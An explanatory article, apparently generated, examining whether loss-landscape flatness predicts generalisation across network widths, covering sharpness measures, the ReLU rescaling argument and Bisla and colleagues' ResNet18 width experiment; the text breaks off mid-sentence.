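# Why wide neural networks can generalise well in sharp minima, and what this means for flatness as a predictor

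## Generalisation, width and the flat-minima idea

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the network's outputs match a fixed collection of examples, the training set. The training loss is the average mismatch over that set. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. People build networks to use on other examples, so the most important measure is the test error, which is the share of unseen examples that the network gets wrong. A network generalises well when its performance on the training set carries over to unseen data.

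An old idea links this ability to the shape of the training loss, viewed as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, with the trained network at the bottom of a valley. According to this idea, a network in a broad, flat valley generalises better than one in a narrow, steep valley. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) still lists it as a widely discussed heuristic. Wide networks are a problem for the heuristic because they can generalise better than narrow networks while sitting in steeper valleys.

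The generalisation gap is the error on unseen data minus the error on the training data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) computes it from the share of misclassified examples, while *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) computes it from the loss. A network with 1 per cent training error and 9 per cent test error has a gap of 8 percentage points. A network that guesses at random on both sets has a gap near zero, so a small gap does not guarantee a good network. But when the training error is zero, the gap equals the test error, and most large networks in this literature have training error at or near zero.

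### Width and capacity

Width is the number of units in each layer of a network (or channels, in the convolutional networks that process images). A network with d inputs, one hidden layer of H units and K outputs has (d + 1)H + (H + 1)K parameters, where each "+ 1" accounts for the constant term that a unit adds. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained networks of this kind on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ten classes, so each additional hidden unit added 795 parameters. In deeper networks, the count grows roughly with the square of the width when neighbouring hidden layers widen together.

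Capacity is how rich a set of functions a network can fit. Belkin and colleagues equate it with the parameter count, a convenient but rough measure. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity and gives the example of a fifteenth-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher-order coefficients. Given points on a straight line, it fits a straight line, because the penalties keep the other coefficients near zero. In Wilson's comparison, it matched or outperformed both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one at every data size on all three test problems.

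The interpolation threshold is the size at which a network can just fit its training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues expect it where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples times the number of outputs. Their digit experiment used 4,000 images in ten classes, so they expected the threshold at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, and they observed it there. The same rule gives about a billion parameters for ImageNet, which has roughly a million images in a thousand classes. Whether a network counts as large therefore depends on the data as much as on the network.

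As networks grow towards the interpolation threshold, test error first falls and then climbs to a peak. Beyond the threshold it falls again, often below its earlier low point. Belkin and colleagues called this pattern double descent. Cheng and Spiegel reproduced it in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) by varying the width of image classifiers trained on partly random labels, and they write that its cause is still not well understood in full generality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent does not imply that a larger network always generalises better.

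### Flat and sharp minima in one dimension

In a simple example, a network has a single weight, its training loss is a parabola as a function of that weight, and training stops at the lowest point. The loss on unseen data forms a second curve, which will not match the first exactly because the training set is only a sample. The simplest assumption is that the test curve has the same shape and the same lowest value but is shifted slightly to one side.

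The network stays at the bottom of the training curve, which lies a little way up the side of the test curve. If the parabola has curvature (second derivative) a and the sideways shift is s, the test loss exceeds the training loss by ½as². With a shift of 0.1, the extra loss is 0.005 for a flat minimum of curvature 1 and 0.5 for a sharp minimum of curvature 100.

For a network with many weights, *ZENITH* (2026) gives the same expression as an upper bound, where *a* is now the largest curvature in any direction and *s* is the length of the shift. *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* (Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru, 2021) defines the shift as the line from a minimum of the training loss to the corresponding minimum of the test loss.

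The penalty depends on both the curvature and the shift, but the drawing emphasises the curvature. A curvature of 100 with a shift of 0.005 gives a penalty of 0.00125, a quarter of the flat minimum's penalty above. Equal shifts are a fair assumption for two training runs of the same network on the same data set, but there is no obvious reason to expect them for a narrow and a wide network, which differ in the number of weights and often in the typical size of each weight. Bradley and colleagues note that the shift is unknown during training, so the assumption can't be checked at that stage.

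### Where the idea comes from

The flat-minima idea began with Hinton and van Camp (1993), who argued in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple* that, to avoid fitting noise, a network's weights should contain less information than the training targets do. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) connected this argument to the error landscape, defining a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant.

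The argument for flat minima is based on the number of bits needed to record the weights. Suppose a weight lies between 0 and 1, and we record it by repeatedly halving the interval and noting which half contains it. If the network works only when the weight is correct to within a thousandth, this takes ten halvings, hence ten bits. If the weight may be off by a quarter, two bits are enough. The description length is the total number of bits for all the weights, and it is short for a flat minimum. The minimum description length principle, a formal version of the preference for simple explanations, then predicts low error on new data. But networks of different widths have different numbers of weights, so comparing how flat each direction is does not determine which network has the shorter description.

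An earlier conference paper by the same pair, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, states two assumptions behind the argument. The first, "closeness", is that each minimum of the training error lies near weights that also fit the full data well. This is the small shift in the one-dimensional picture. The second is that the weights can vary somewhat and still fit the full data.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training algorithm that searches for flat minima. In one test they trained networks on 200 noisy examples and measured the error on 120,000 new examples from the same source. Because of the noise, no method can get the error below about 9.27 per cent. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, while ten networks that started from the same weights but trained with the flat-minimum search ended 0.00 to 0.25 percentage points above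 it. Every network had 20 hidden units, so the difference did not come from width. But the search switched off all but one of those units, which makes it hard to say how much of the benefit came from flatness and how much from a smaller working network.

The idea became prominent in deep learning through *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016). Gradient descent normally estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Large batches are easier to spread over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they gave worse test accuracy. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was similar in most cases, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 points lower with large batches in all six. (They call this loss of accuracy the "generalization gap",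 which differs from the gap defined above.) They then measured how far the loss could rise within a small box around the final weights, and found the large-batch solutions about 9 to 220 times sharper. They argued that the noise in small-batch steps shakes the weights out of narrow valleys.

Each of these comparisons uses two copies of the same architecture, so the study tests the effect of batch size, not width. Its appendix also reports a result that fits poorly with the flat-minima idea. When the researchers enlarged the training set with rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the images, large-batch training roughly caught up with small-batch training. On one network, large-batch training reached 65.9 per cent test accuracy, against 63.1 per cent for small-batch training, even though its minima were still sharp.

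Objections arrived within a year. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposed longer training as the remedy. A later survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), reports the finding that accuracy fell because large-batch training made fewer weight updates, and recovered once researchers adjusted the number of updates. Batch size alone was therefore not the cause. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) questioned the notion of flatness itself, observing that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber meant the size of a region while Keskar and colleagues meant the worst loss inside a box.

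### Prediction and cause

The flat-minima idea usually combines two claims. The first is that flatness predicts generalisation, so of two trained networks, the one in the flatter minimum will have the smaller generalisation gap. The second is that flatness causes good generalisation, so flattening a network's minimum, with all else equal, would shrink its gap. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates out a further assumption, that gradient descent tends to end up in flat minima because they fill more of the weight space. This assumption is about training, and it can be true or false regardless of whether the other two claims hold.

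Jiang and colleagues describe how a sharpness measure can correlate with the generalisation gap without influencing it. Suppose that changing some training setting lowers both. The setting may lower the measure, which in turn reduces the gap, or it may act on each separately. The correlation looks the same in both cases.

Experiments that directly change flatness give better evidence about cause. Several use grokking, in which a network first memorises its training set and only much later, often abruptly, does well on unseen examples. Han and colleagues penalised flat solutions during training and found that this delayed generalisation, even in standard image classifiers that do not normally show such a delay. They conclude that flatness is potentially necessary. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) did the opposite, training small transformers to add numbers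 modulo 97 or 113 with a method that seeks flat minima. The networks became much flatter but kept memorising rather than generalising. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is enough to trigger generalisation in this task, and adding the flat-seeking method to it made generalisation happen up to four times sooner. Harwani also constructed two small networks by hand with exactly the same total curvature, one that memorises and one that has learnt the rule.

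On this evidence, flatness is not sufficient for good generalisation. Whether it is necessary is still disputed. Harwani reports sharp solutions that generalise, and objects that the measure used by Han and colleagues changes when a network merely becomes more confident. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, add that a network that generalises perfectly can have a sharper minimum when the problem requires a tighter boundary between classes. Wilson argues that the link between flatness and generalisation is not spurious, because flatter solutions compress better and tend to leave more room around the decision boundary, but grants that flatness is one of several factors.

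Flatness could be a poor predictor of generalisation across widths even if flattening any one network would help it generalise. Suppose that widening a network sharpens its minimum and also, by a separate route, improves its generalisation. The flattest networks would then be the narrowest ones, which generalise worst.

### Scoring a predictor

Testing the first claim requires a score. Take a set of trained networks and record two numbers for each, its gap and its value on some sharpness measure. The Kendall rank correlation considers every pair of networks in the set. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. Leaving ties aside,

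τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (all pairs).

The rank correlation is 1 when the two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. It depends only on order, so a network that is a hundred times sharper than the next one in the ranking contributes no more than one that is slightly sharper.

The invented numbers below describe networks of three widths, each trained once with small batches and once with large ones.

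| Units per layer | Gap, small batch | Measure, small batch | Gap, large batch | Measure, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| 128 | 10 | 3 | 16 | 30 |
| 256 | 8 | 5 | 14 | 50 |

For the small-batch networks, the gap falls with width while the measure rises, so all three pairs disagree and τ = −3/3 = −1. Swapping the measures of the two narrower networks would change the column to 3, 2, 5. The pair formed by 64 and 128 units would then agree, the other two would still disagree, and τ would be (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

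Pooling all six networks from the original numbers gives 15 pairs. In the six pairs that share a batch size, the measure and the gap rank the two networks in opposite orders. In the other nine they rank them in the same order, because every large-batch network has both a larger gap and a higher measure than every small-batch one. The pooled score is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2, which is positive even though the measure ranks the widths in the wrong order at both batch sizes.

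Jiang and colleagues introduced the single-setting coefficient (they call it "granulated") to expose this kind of masking. For width, it is the average of τ over groups of networks that differ only in width, with one group for each combination of the other settings. In the table, the coefficient is −1 for width and 1 for batch size. Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings across more than 10,000 networks, and they use an example to show how much a pooled score can overstate a measure's quality. A measure that tracked depth perfectly but ranked networks of equal depth at random would score 0.362 on the pool but only 0.11 on the average of the seven single-setting coefficients.

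Such a coefficient is often averaged over very small groups. With three widths, τ within a group can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. A width coefficient of −0.5 would therefore be an average over many groups, and the measure may well have ordered the widths correctly in some of them.

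## The ways of measuring sharpness

Computing a rank correlation requires one sharpness value for each network. For a network with a single weight, the curvature of the loss at its minimum would be enough. With a million weights, the loss can curve by a different amount in every direction, so researchers have to decide which directions count, how far from the minimum to look, and whether to allow for the size of the weights. *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (Bisla, Wang and Choromanska, 2022) computes ten measures for its image classifiers. Nine of them depend on the shape of the loss, while Shannon entropy depends only on how evenly a network spreads its predicted probabilities over the classes.

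### Curvature at the minimum

Write w for the list of all n weights and L(w) for the training loss. The Hessian, H, is the n-by-n table of second derivatives of L. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. Near a minimum, where every slope is zero, a small step d raises the loss by about

L(w + d) − L(w) ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ.

There are always n perpendicular directions along which this expression splits into n separate parabolas. Their curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, λ₁ (the largest) to λₙ, and at a minimum none of them is negative. Four measures condense these eigenvalues into one number:

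- The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The other directions have no effect on it.
- The trace, λ₁ + … + λₙ, rises with the steepness of the curved directions and also with how many there are. It equals the sum of the diagonal entries of H.
- The Frobenius norm, √(λ₁² + … + λₙ²), also covers every direction, but the squares make it depend mostly on the steepest few.
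- The effective dimensionality, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + 1), is roughly a count of the directions with curvature well above 1. Each of those adds almost 1 to the sum, and each nearly flat direction adds almost 0.

Measures of sharpness can disagree about which of two minima is sharper. Suppose one minimum has curvature 100 in a single direction, another has curvature 1 in 200 directions, and both are flat in all other directions. The first has the larger top Hessian eigenvalue, but the second has the larger trace (200 versus 100).

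| Measure | One direction of curvature 100 | 200 directions of curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
| Trace | 100 | 200 |
| Frobenius norm | 100 | 14.1 |
| Effective dimensionality | 0.99 | 100 |

The largest eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm rank the first minimum as sharper, and the trace and the effective dimensionality rank it as flatter.

Effective dimensionality comes from Bayesian statistics. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, interpret it as the number of directions in weight space that the training data have determined. In a linear model with more weights than examples, the data can determine at most as many directions as there are examples. The general formula sums λᵢ/(λᵢ + z) over the Hessian's eigenvalues λᵢ, where the constant z sets how much curvature a direction needs to count as determined. Bisla and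 colleagues used z = 1.

Because its threshold is fixed, effective dimensionality is insensitive to some changes. Bisla and colleagues tested it on artificial losses with 100 weights and known eigenvalues. It followed the change better than any other measure when they flattened a growing share of the directions almost completely, but it responded poorly when they lowered all the eigenvalues together from about 100 to about 1. By its formula, effective dimensionality falls only from 99 to 50 in the second test, while the trace falls a hundredfold.

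For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so researchers don't compute it in full. Programs can multiply it by a vector without storing it, and repeated multiplications give estimates of its eigenvalues. Bisla and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue, the trace and the effective dimensionality from 100 computed eigenvalues.

### The worst nearby point

Keskar and colleagues considered the eigenvalues too expensive to compute and looked for the highest loss near the trained weights instead. Their measure, ε-sharpness, is

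100 × (max L(w + d) − L(w)) / (1 + L(w)), where |dᵢ| ≤ ε(|wᵢ| + 1) for every weight,

with ε set to 0.001 or 0.0005. The permitted step is a little larger for larger weights. But most weights in a trained network are far smaller than 1, so the "+ 1" dominates and the box has nearly the same width in every direction.

If the region is a ball of radius ε instead of a box, the highest loss lies along the steepest direction. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* gives the measure, without the factor of 100, as about λ₁ε²/(2(1 + L(w))). For small ε, this measure therefore gives the same information as the largest eigenvalue. Bisla and colleagues instead fixed the rise in loss at 0.1, searched for the distance R at which the loss has risen by that much, and used 1/R as the measure. On a parabola, 1/R = √(5λ₁), so it ranks networks in the same order as λ₁.

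The measured ε-sharpness also depends on how well the search finds the worst point. Keskar and colleagues ran ten iterations of an optimiser, while Bisla and colleagues simply stepped in the direction of the gradient. In the test that lowered all the eigenvalues together, Bisla and colleagues' version hardly changed, although the formula predicts a tenfold fall. The search procedure is a likely cause, because the gradient is zero at an exact minimum and gives no direction to step in.

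The direction in which the loss rises most may also be unusual. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5 per cent of the dimensions and was relatively flat in the rest. They therefore repeated the measurement inside random 100-dimensional slices. The values were lower than in the full space, but at ε = 0.001 the large-batch solutions were still 12 to 84 times sharper than the small-batch ones.

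### Random noise and the trace

Another approach is to disturb all the weights at random and average the damage. The low-pass filter measure of Bisla and colleagues is

average of L(w + d), where each dᵢ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The low-pass filter measure averages the loss over nearby points, which are reached by adding random noise to the weights. The noise had σ = 0.01 for every weight in every network, and the average was estimated from repeated draws. The name comes from signal processing, where a low-pass filter removes rapid oscillations from a sound. Averaging the loss smooths out narrow dips in the same way.

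For small σ, there is a simple link to curvature. The rise in loss is about ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ, and the noise in one weight is independent of the noise in another. So when i and j differ, dᵢdⱼ is as often positive as negative and averages zero. When i = j, it averages σ². Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives, which gives

average rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) × trace of H.

The approximation also holds if training stops a little short of the minimum, because the slopes contribute terms proportional to dᵢ, and those average to zero too. With σ = 0.01, a trace of 2,000 gives an average rise of 0.1.

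Whether σ is small depends on the size of the network. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to each of n weights moves the network a total distance of about σ√n. For σ = 0.01 and a million weights, that distance is about 10, even though no single weight moves far. The loss may not follow a parabola over such a distance, in which case the low-pass filter measure and the trace can rank networks differently.

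*Entropy-SGD* takes the averaging idea in another direction. *Entropy-SGD* (2016) is a training method that seeks out wide valleys by maximising a quantity called local entropy,

F(w) = ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′,

which is high when many settings w′ close to w have a low loss. The constant γ controls how close they must be. If the loss is an exact parabola in every direction, F(w) equals −L(w) − ½ Σ ln(λᵢ + γ) plus a constant that depends only on the number of weights, so F falls as curvature rises.

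Bisla and colleagues found that F needed too much computation, so they used the length of its gradient instead. This equals γ times the distance between w and the average of the nearby settings w′, with low-loss settings counting for more. It is a questionable substitute because, at the bottom of an exact parabola, that average is w itself, so the gradient is zero whether the valley is wide or narrow. A non-zero value means that the loss around w is lopsided, or that the estimate of the average, which comes from a limited number of noisy steps, is inaccurate.

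### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistical learning theory, supplies a guarantee that involves the same kind of noise. Before training, fix some reference weights w₀, usually the random starting weights or zero. After training, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the trained weights w. In the form that Bisla and colleagues use, the bound is

average test error ≤ average training error + √( (D²/(2σ²) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ),

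where both averages are over the noise, D is the distance from w₀ to w, and m is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of the training set.

The noisy network will do almost as well on new data as on the training data if training did not move the weights far compared with the noise they can tolerate. The term D²/(2σ²) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over weights with the same spread σ, a reference distribution centred on w₀ and a trained one centred on w. It is related to the description length in the flat-minima argument because it measures the information needed to specify the trained distribution to someone who already knows the reference one. Less information is needed when the two distributions overlap heavily.

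The bound needs both the distance and the noise because neither is informative alone. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 training images. If D = 10 and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is about 0.22 with σ = 0.1. With σ = 0.01, it is about 2.2, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Larger noise therefore shrinks this term, but it also raises the average training error. A flat minimum permits larger noise with little increase in that error. How much this helps depends on D, since a σ of 0.1 is large if the weights have moved by 1 and tiny if they have moved by 1,000.

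Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that ε-sharpness alone predicted generalisation poorly in their experiments. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, some with the true labels and some with random labels, which a network can only memorise. Among smaller networks, those trained on random labels had lower ε-sharpness, although they generalised worse. They also trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a growing number of randomly labelled ones. The test error rose, and ε-sharpness tracked it poorly. Combining the rise in loss under noise with the size of the weights worked better. Among networks with equal rises in loss, those with higher test error had larger weights.

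The PAC-Bayes measure is half of the expression inside the larger brackets of the bound:

D²/(4σ²) + ½ ln(m/δ), where σ is the noise at which the average training loss has risen by 0.1.

Since m and δ are the same for every network in a comparison, only D²/σ² affects the ranking. If the noise–trace approximation holds up to a rise in loss of 0.1, then σ² ≈ 0.2/trace, and the first term becomes about 1.25 × D² × trace. A network can therefore have a high PAC-Bayes measure because its minimum is sharp or because its weights moved far during training.

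Bisla and colleagues are unclear about how they chose σ. Their algorithm searches for a separate σ for each network, but a remark in the same supplement gives σ = 0.01 for the PAC-Bayes measure. The search fits the definition better. With σ = 0.01 for every network, the measure would rank networks by distance alone and contain no information about flatness.

Strictly, the bound is not valid if σ is chosen after training. Jiang and colleagues correct for this by searching among fewer than 20,000 values fixed in advance, which adds about 10 (the logarithm of 20,000) to the numerator. This is small compared with the 5,000 that D²/(2σ²) contributes in the example with σ = 0.1. Jiang and colleagues also tested 1/σ² without the distance, and note that nearly all existing bounds are too loose to guarantee anything for current networks. The PAC-Bayes measure therefore has to be judged, like the others,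 by how well it ranks networks.

### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that depends on the weights and the curvature together. Bisla and colleagues compute it as

Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ.

This is the expression for the rise in loss, without the factor ½, when the step d is the weight vector w. It therefore reflects how the loss changes when all the weights grow or shrink in proportion. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues λᵢ, each multiplied by the square of w's component along its eigenvector.

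In a network of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise, growing all the weights in proportion only makes the outputs larger. Liang and colleagues proved that, for such networks without constant terms, the norm depends only on the outputs, the loss and the number of layers. Two networks of equal depth that compute the same function therefore have the same Fisher–Rao norm, however different their weights. (Their original definition uses squared gradients in place of the Hessian, and the two agree under certain conditions.)

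### Three groups of measures

| Group | Measures | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Worst direction | Largest eigenvalue, ε-sharpness | The steepest direction only |
| Sum over all directions | Trace, Frobenius norm, effective dimensionality, Fisher–Rao norm | How many directions curve, and how steeply |
| Noise of a fixed absolute size | Low-pass filter measure, PAC-Bayes measure, local-entropy gradient | The loss some way from the minimum, and the size of the weights compared with the noise |

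"Fixed absolute size" means that a weight of 0.001 and a weight of 1 receive noise of the same standard deviation. The PAC-Bayes measure belongs in this group because, although σ varies between networks, every weight within a network gets the same σ. The local-entropy gradient does too, because γ restrains every weight equally. Magnitude-aware measures are meant to correct this by scaling the disturbance to each weight's magnitude.

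These groups overlap. When one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the Frobenius norm is almost a worst-direction measure, and for very small σ the low-pass filter measure reduces to the trace. The Fisher–Rao norm differs from the others in its group because it also depends on the weights.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

In 2017, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* exposed a weakness in most of these measures. If the input to a ReLU unit grows tenfold, so does its output. Multiplying all the weights entering a layer of ReLU units by 10 and dividing all the weights leaving it by 10 therefore gives a network with the same output for every input. This changes the sharpness without changing the test error or the generalisation gap.

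A network with two weights multiplies its input by u, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by v. It is trained on one example, with input 1 and target 1, using half the squared error as the loss. For positive weights, the loss is ½(uv − 1)², so every pair with uv = 1 is a minimum. The Hessian at such a minimum has v² and u² on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries, so its eigenvalues are u² + v² and 0.

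The network with u = 1 and v = 1 and its rescaled version with u = 10 and v = 0.1 both return every positive input unchanged.

| Measure | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Effective dimensionality | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| ε-sharpness (as 1/R) | 3.2 | 22.4 |
| Low-pass filter measure, σ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
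| PAC-Bayes measure, distance term | 5 | 12,503 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | 4 |

The ε-sharpness and PAC-Bayes rows use a parabolic approximation to the loss. The PAC-Bayes row also includes the weights' distance from zero, which makes that measure worse because rescaling has both lengthened the weight vector and sharpened the minimum. The low-pass row closely matches the noise–trace formula, because the exact average rise is (σ²/2)(u² + v²) + σ⁴/2 and the last term is only 0.00005. Only the Fisher–Rao norm is unaffected by the rescaling.

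In networks of any size, multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α also divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². If the Hessian is not zero, a suitable α can make its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* shows that rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once in deeper networks, so averaging over directions does not solve the problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness, the size of the connected region with nearly constant error, fails for a different reason. The low-loss strip around the curve uv = 1 has infinite area, so every minimum counts as infinitely flat. The only measure the proofs do not cover is Keskar and colleagues' version of ε-sharpness restricted to random subspaces.

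The claim that sharp minima generalise badly therefore can't hold for all possible settings of the weights. For every network that generalises well, there is another that generalises equally well in an arbitrarily sharp minimum. But training might never produce these sharp networks, so sharpness could still be a good predictor among the networks that people actually train.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, give a reason to think that training avoids the extreme cases. They studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the two-weight network, u changes at the rate −(uv − 1)v and v at the rate −(uv − 1)u. Both u² and v² therefore change at the rate −2uv(uv − 1), so the difference u² − v² stays constant. If both weights start close to zero, the difference stays close to zero. The difference is 0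 at u = v = 1 and 99.99 at u = 10, v = 0.1, so gradient flow from small weights can reach the first minimum but not the second.

Du and colleagues proved the same for the weights entering and leaving every hidden unit in fully connected ReLU networks, and for whole layers in convolutional ones. For gradient descent with steps of ordinary size, they proved it only for matrix factorisation, a simpler problem, and only if the steps shrink over time. These results make very unbalanced networks unlikely, but balanced networks from different training runs can still differ in their typical weight size.

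*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) treats the rescaled networks as pathological cases and argues that sharpness and test error correlate strongly in practice. It cites the success of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the loss at the worst nearby point, and the high ranking of sharpness measures in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Both are good evidence against dismissing sharpness altogether. But SAM is usually compared with ordinary training of the same architecture, and the overall ranking averages over seven settings, so neither shows that sharpness can be compared between networks of different widths.

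A more direct response is to remove the arbitrary scaling before measuring. Bisla and colleagues divided each filter (the group of weights that feeds one channel) by its norm and moved that factor into a constant that they did not perturb. In the two-weight example, this turns both versions into u = v = 1 with a constant of 1, so every measure in the table gives them equal values. In one of their trained networks, this step changed the loss by no more than a tenth of a per cent. Maddox and colleagues took a simpler precaution and compared only networks with the same parameterisation. Normalising filters deals with rescaling, which keeps the number of weights fixed, but weights can also be added without changing the function, for example by splitting one unit into two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them.

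## The claim and the experiment behind it

Normalising the filters makes it fair to compare two networks that differ only in their scaling, but the measures may still fail to rank ordinary trained networks by how well they generalise. Bisla and colleagues ran a large experiment to see which of their ten measures succeed. They wanted a training method that steers a network towards flat minima, so they needed a measure of flatness that correlates with good generalisation. The low-pass filter measure had the highest correlation, and they built their method, LPF-SGD, on it. Each step of LPF-SGD follows the gradient of the noise-averaged loss instead of the gradient of the loss itself.

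The claim about width was a by-product of this search. The low-pass filter measure ranked networks almost perfectly when they differed in batch size, but mostly in reverse order when they differed in width. Bisla and colleagues took this to mean that a large network in a sharp minimum can generalise better than a small network in a flatter one.

### The 2,916 networks

In the main experiment, Bisla and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network for classifying images, on CIFAR-10. They varied seven settings, including width (32, 48 or 64), batch size, learning rate and momentum (the share of the previous step that each new step of gradient descent carries over).

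In the usual ResNet18, the width is the number of channels in the first group of layers, and later groups have two, four and eight times as many. The common version for small images has 2,724k² + 257k + 10 parameters at width k. That is about 2.8 million parameters at width 32, 6.3 million at width 48 and 11.2 million at width 64. Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb from their work on double descent puts the interpolation threshold at 50,000 images times ten classes, or 500,000 parameters, which this network reaches at a width of 13 or 14. The rule is only a rough guide for a network this deep, but even the narrowest networks in the experiment have more than five times that many parameters, so all three widths are probably well beyond the threshold.

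Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss had fallen to about 0.01. For one image, this loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so an average of 0.01 corresponds to a typical p of 0.99. Jiang and colleagues also trained every network to a fixed loss. Without a fixed stopping loss, some networks would look flatter or sharper only because they had trained for longer.

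Fixing the average training loss at 0.01 also makes the generalisation gap nearly the same as the test error. When a network misclassifies an image, p is at most one half, so the image adds at least 0.69 to the total loss. The network can therefore misclassify at most 1.4 per cent of its training images. Similarly, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports that for CIFAR-10 networks with at most 1 per cent training error, the gap and the test error relate to sharpness in almost identical ways.

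After training, Bisla and colleagues normalised the filters and computed the ten measures. The main text and the supplement list different learning rates. The researchers also discarded some runs without reporting how many, so some groups of networks that differ only in width may have fewer members than planned.

### The scores for width

The single-setting coefficient for width is easier to read as the share of pairs ordered correctly. If there are no ties, a Kendall rank correlation of τ means that the measure and the gap order a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs the same way. Guessing would get half of them right on average.

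| Measure | Coefficient for width | Pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.238 | 62 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.182 | 59 |
| Trace | 0.158 | 58 |
| Effective dimensionality | 0.080 | 54 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.070 | 54 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.004 | 50 |
| ε-sharpness | −0.130 | 44 |
| Low-pass filter measure | −0.762 | 12 |
| Local-entropy gradient | −0.817 | 9 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | −0.836 | 8 |

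Seven of the ten measures rank the widths about as well as guessing would. The other three, the only ones that depend on noise of a fixed absolute size, get about nine pairs in ten wrong.

The low-pass filter measure scored 0.996 for batch size and 0.990 for momentum, so it ordered more than 99 per cent of those pairs correctly. The batch-size result agrees with the more recent *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026), in which a small residual network trained with batches of 8,192 had both a sharper minimum and a larger gap than one trained with batches of 32.

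Its overall score of 0.606 does not show the problem with width. A measure with perfect scores on six settings and −0.762 on the seventh would still average 0.748. Someone who picked this measure for its overall score and then used it to choose between a narrow and a wide network would usually choose the wrong one.

The overall scores also depend on how the networks were trained. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning* (2025), from the same laboratory, scored seven of these measures again on ResNet-type networks that varied in capacity and other settings. With ordinary training, the low-pass filter measure scored 0.730 when the training set included altered copies of the images and 0.738 when it did not. Several measures did better, including the trace (0.817 and 0.792) and the largest eigenvalue (0.773 and 0.799). When four copies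 of each network were instead trained in parallel and repeatedly pulled towards a common centre, the low-pass filter measure scored only 0.074 with the altered images and 0.553 without them. These scores pool all the networks, so even the high ones do not show whether a measure ordered networks of different sizes correctly.

### Separating the gap from the measure

The coefficient of −0.762 combines the relation between width and the gap with the relation between width and the measure. The supplement by Bisla and colleagues reports the two relations separately.

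The coefficient between width and the gap is −0.680, so the wider network had the smaller gap in 84 per cent of pairs. This is the usual benefit of width. The relation between width and the measure varies much more:

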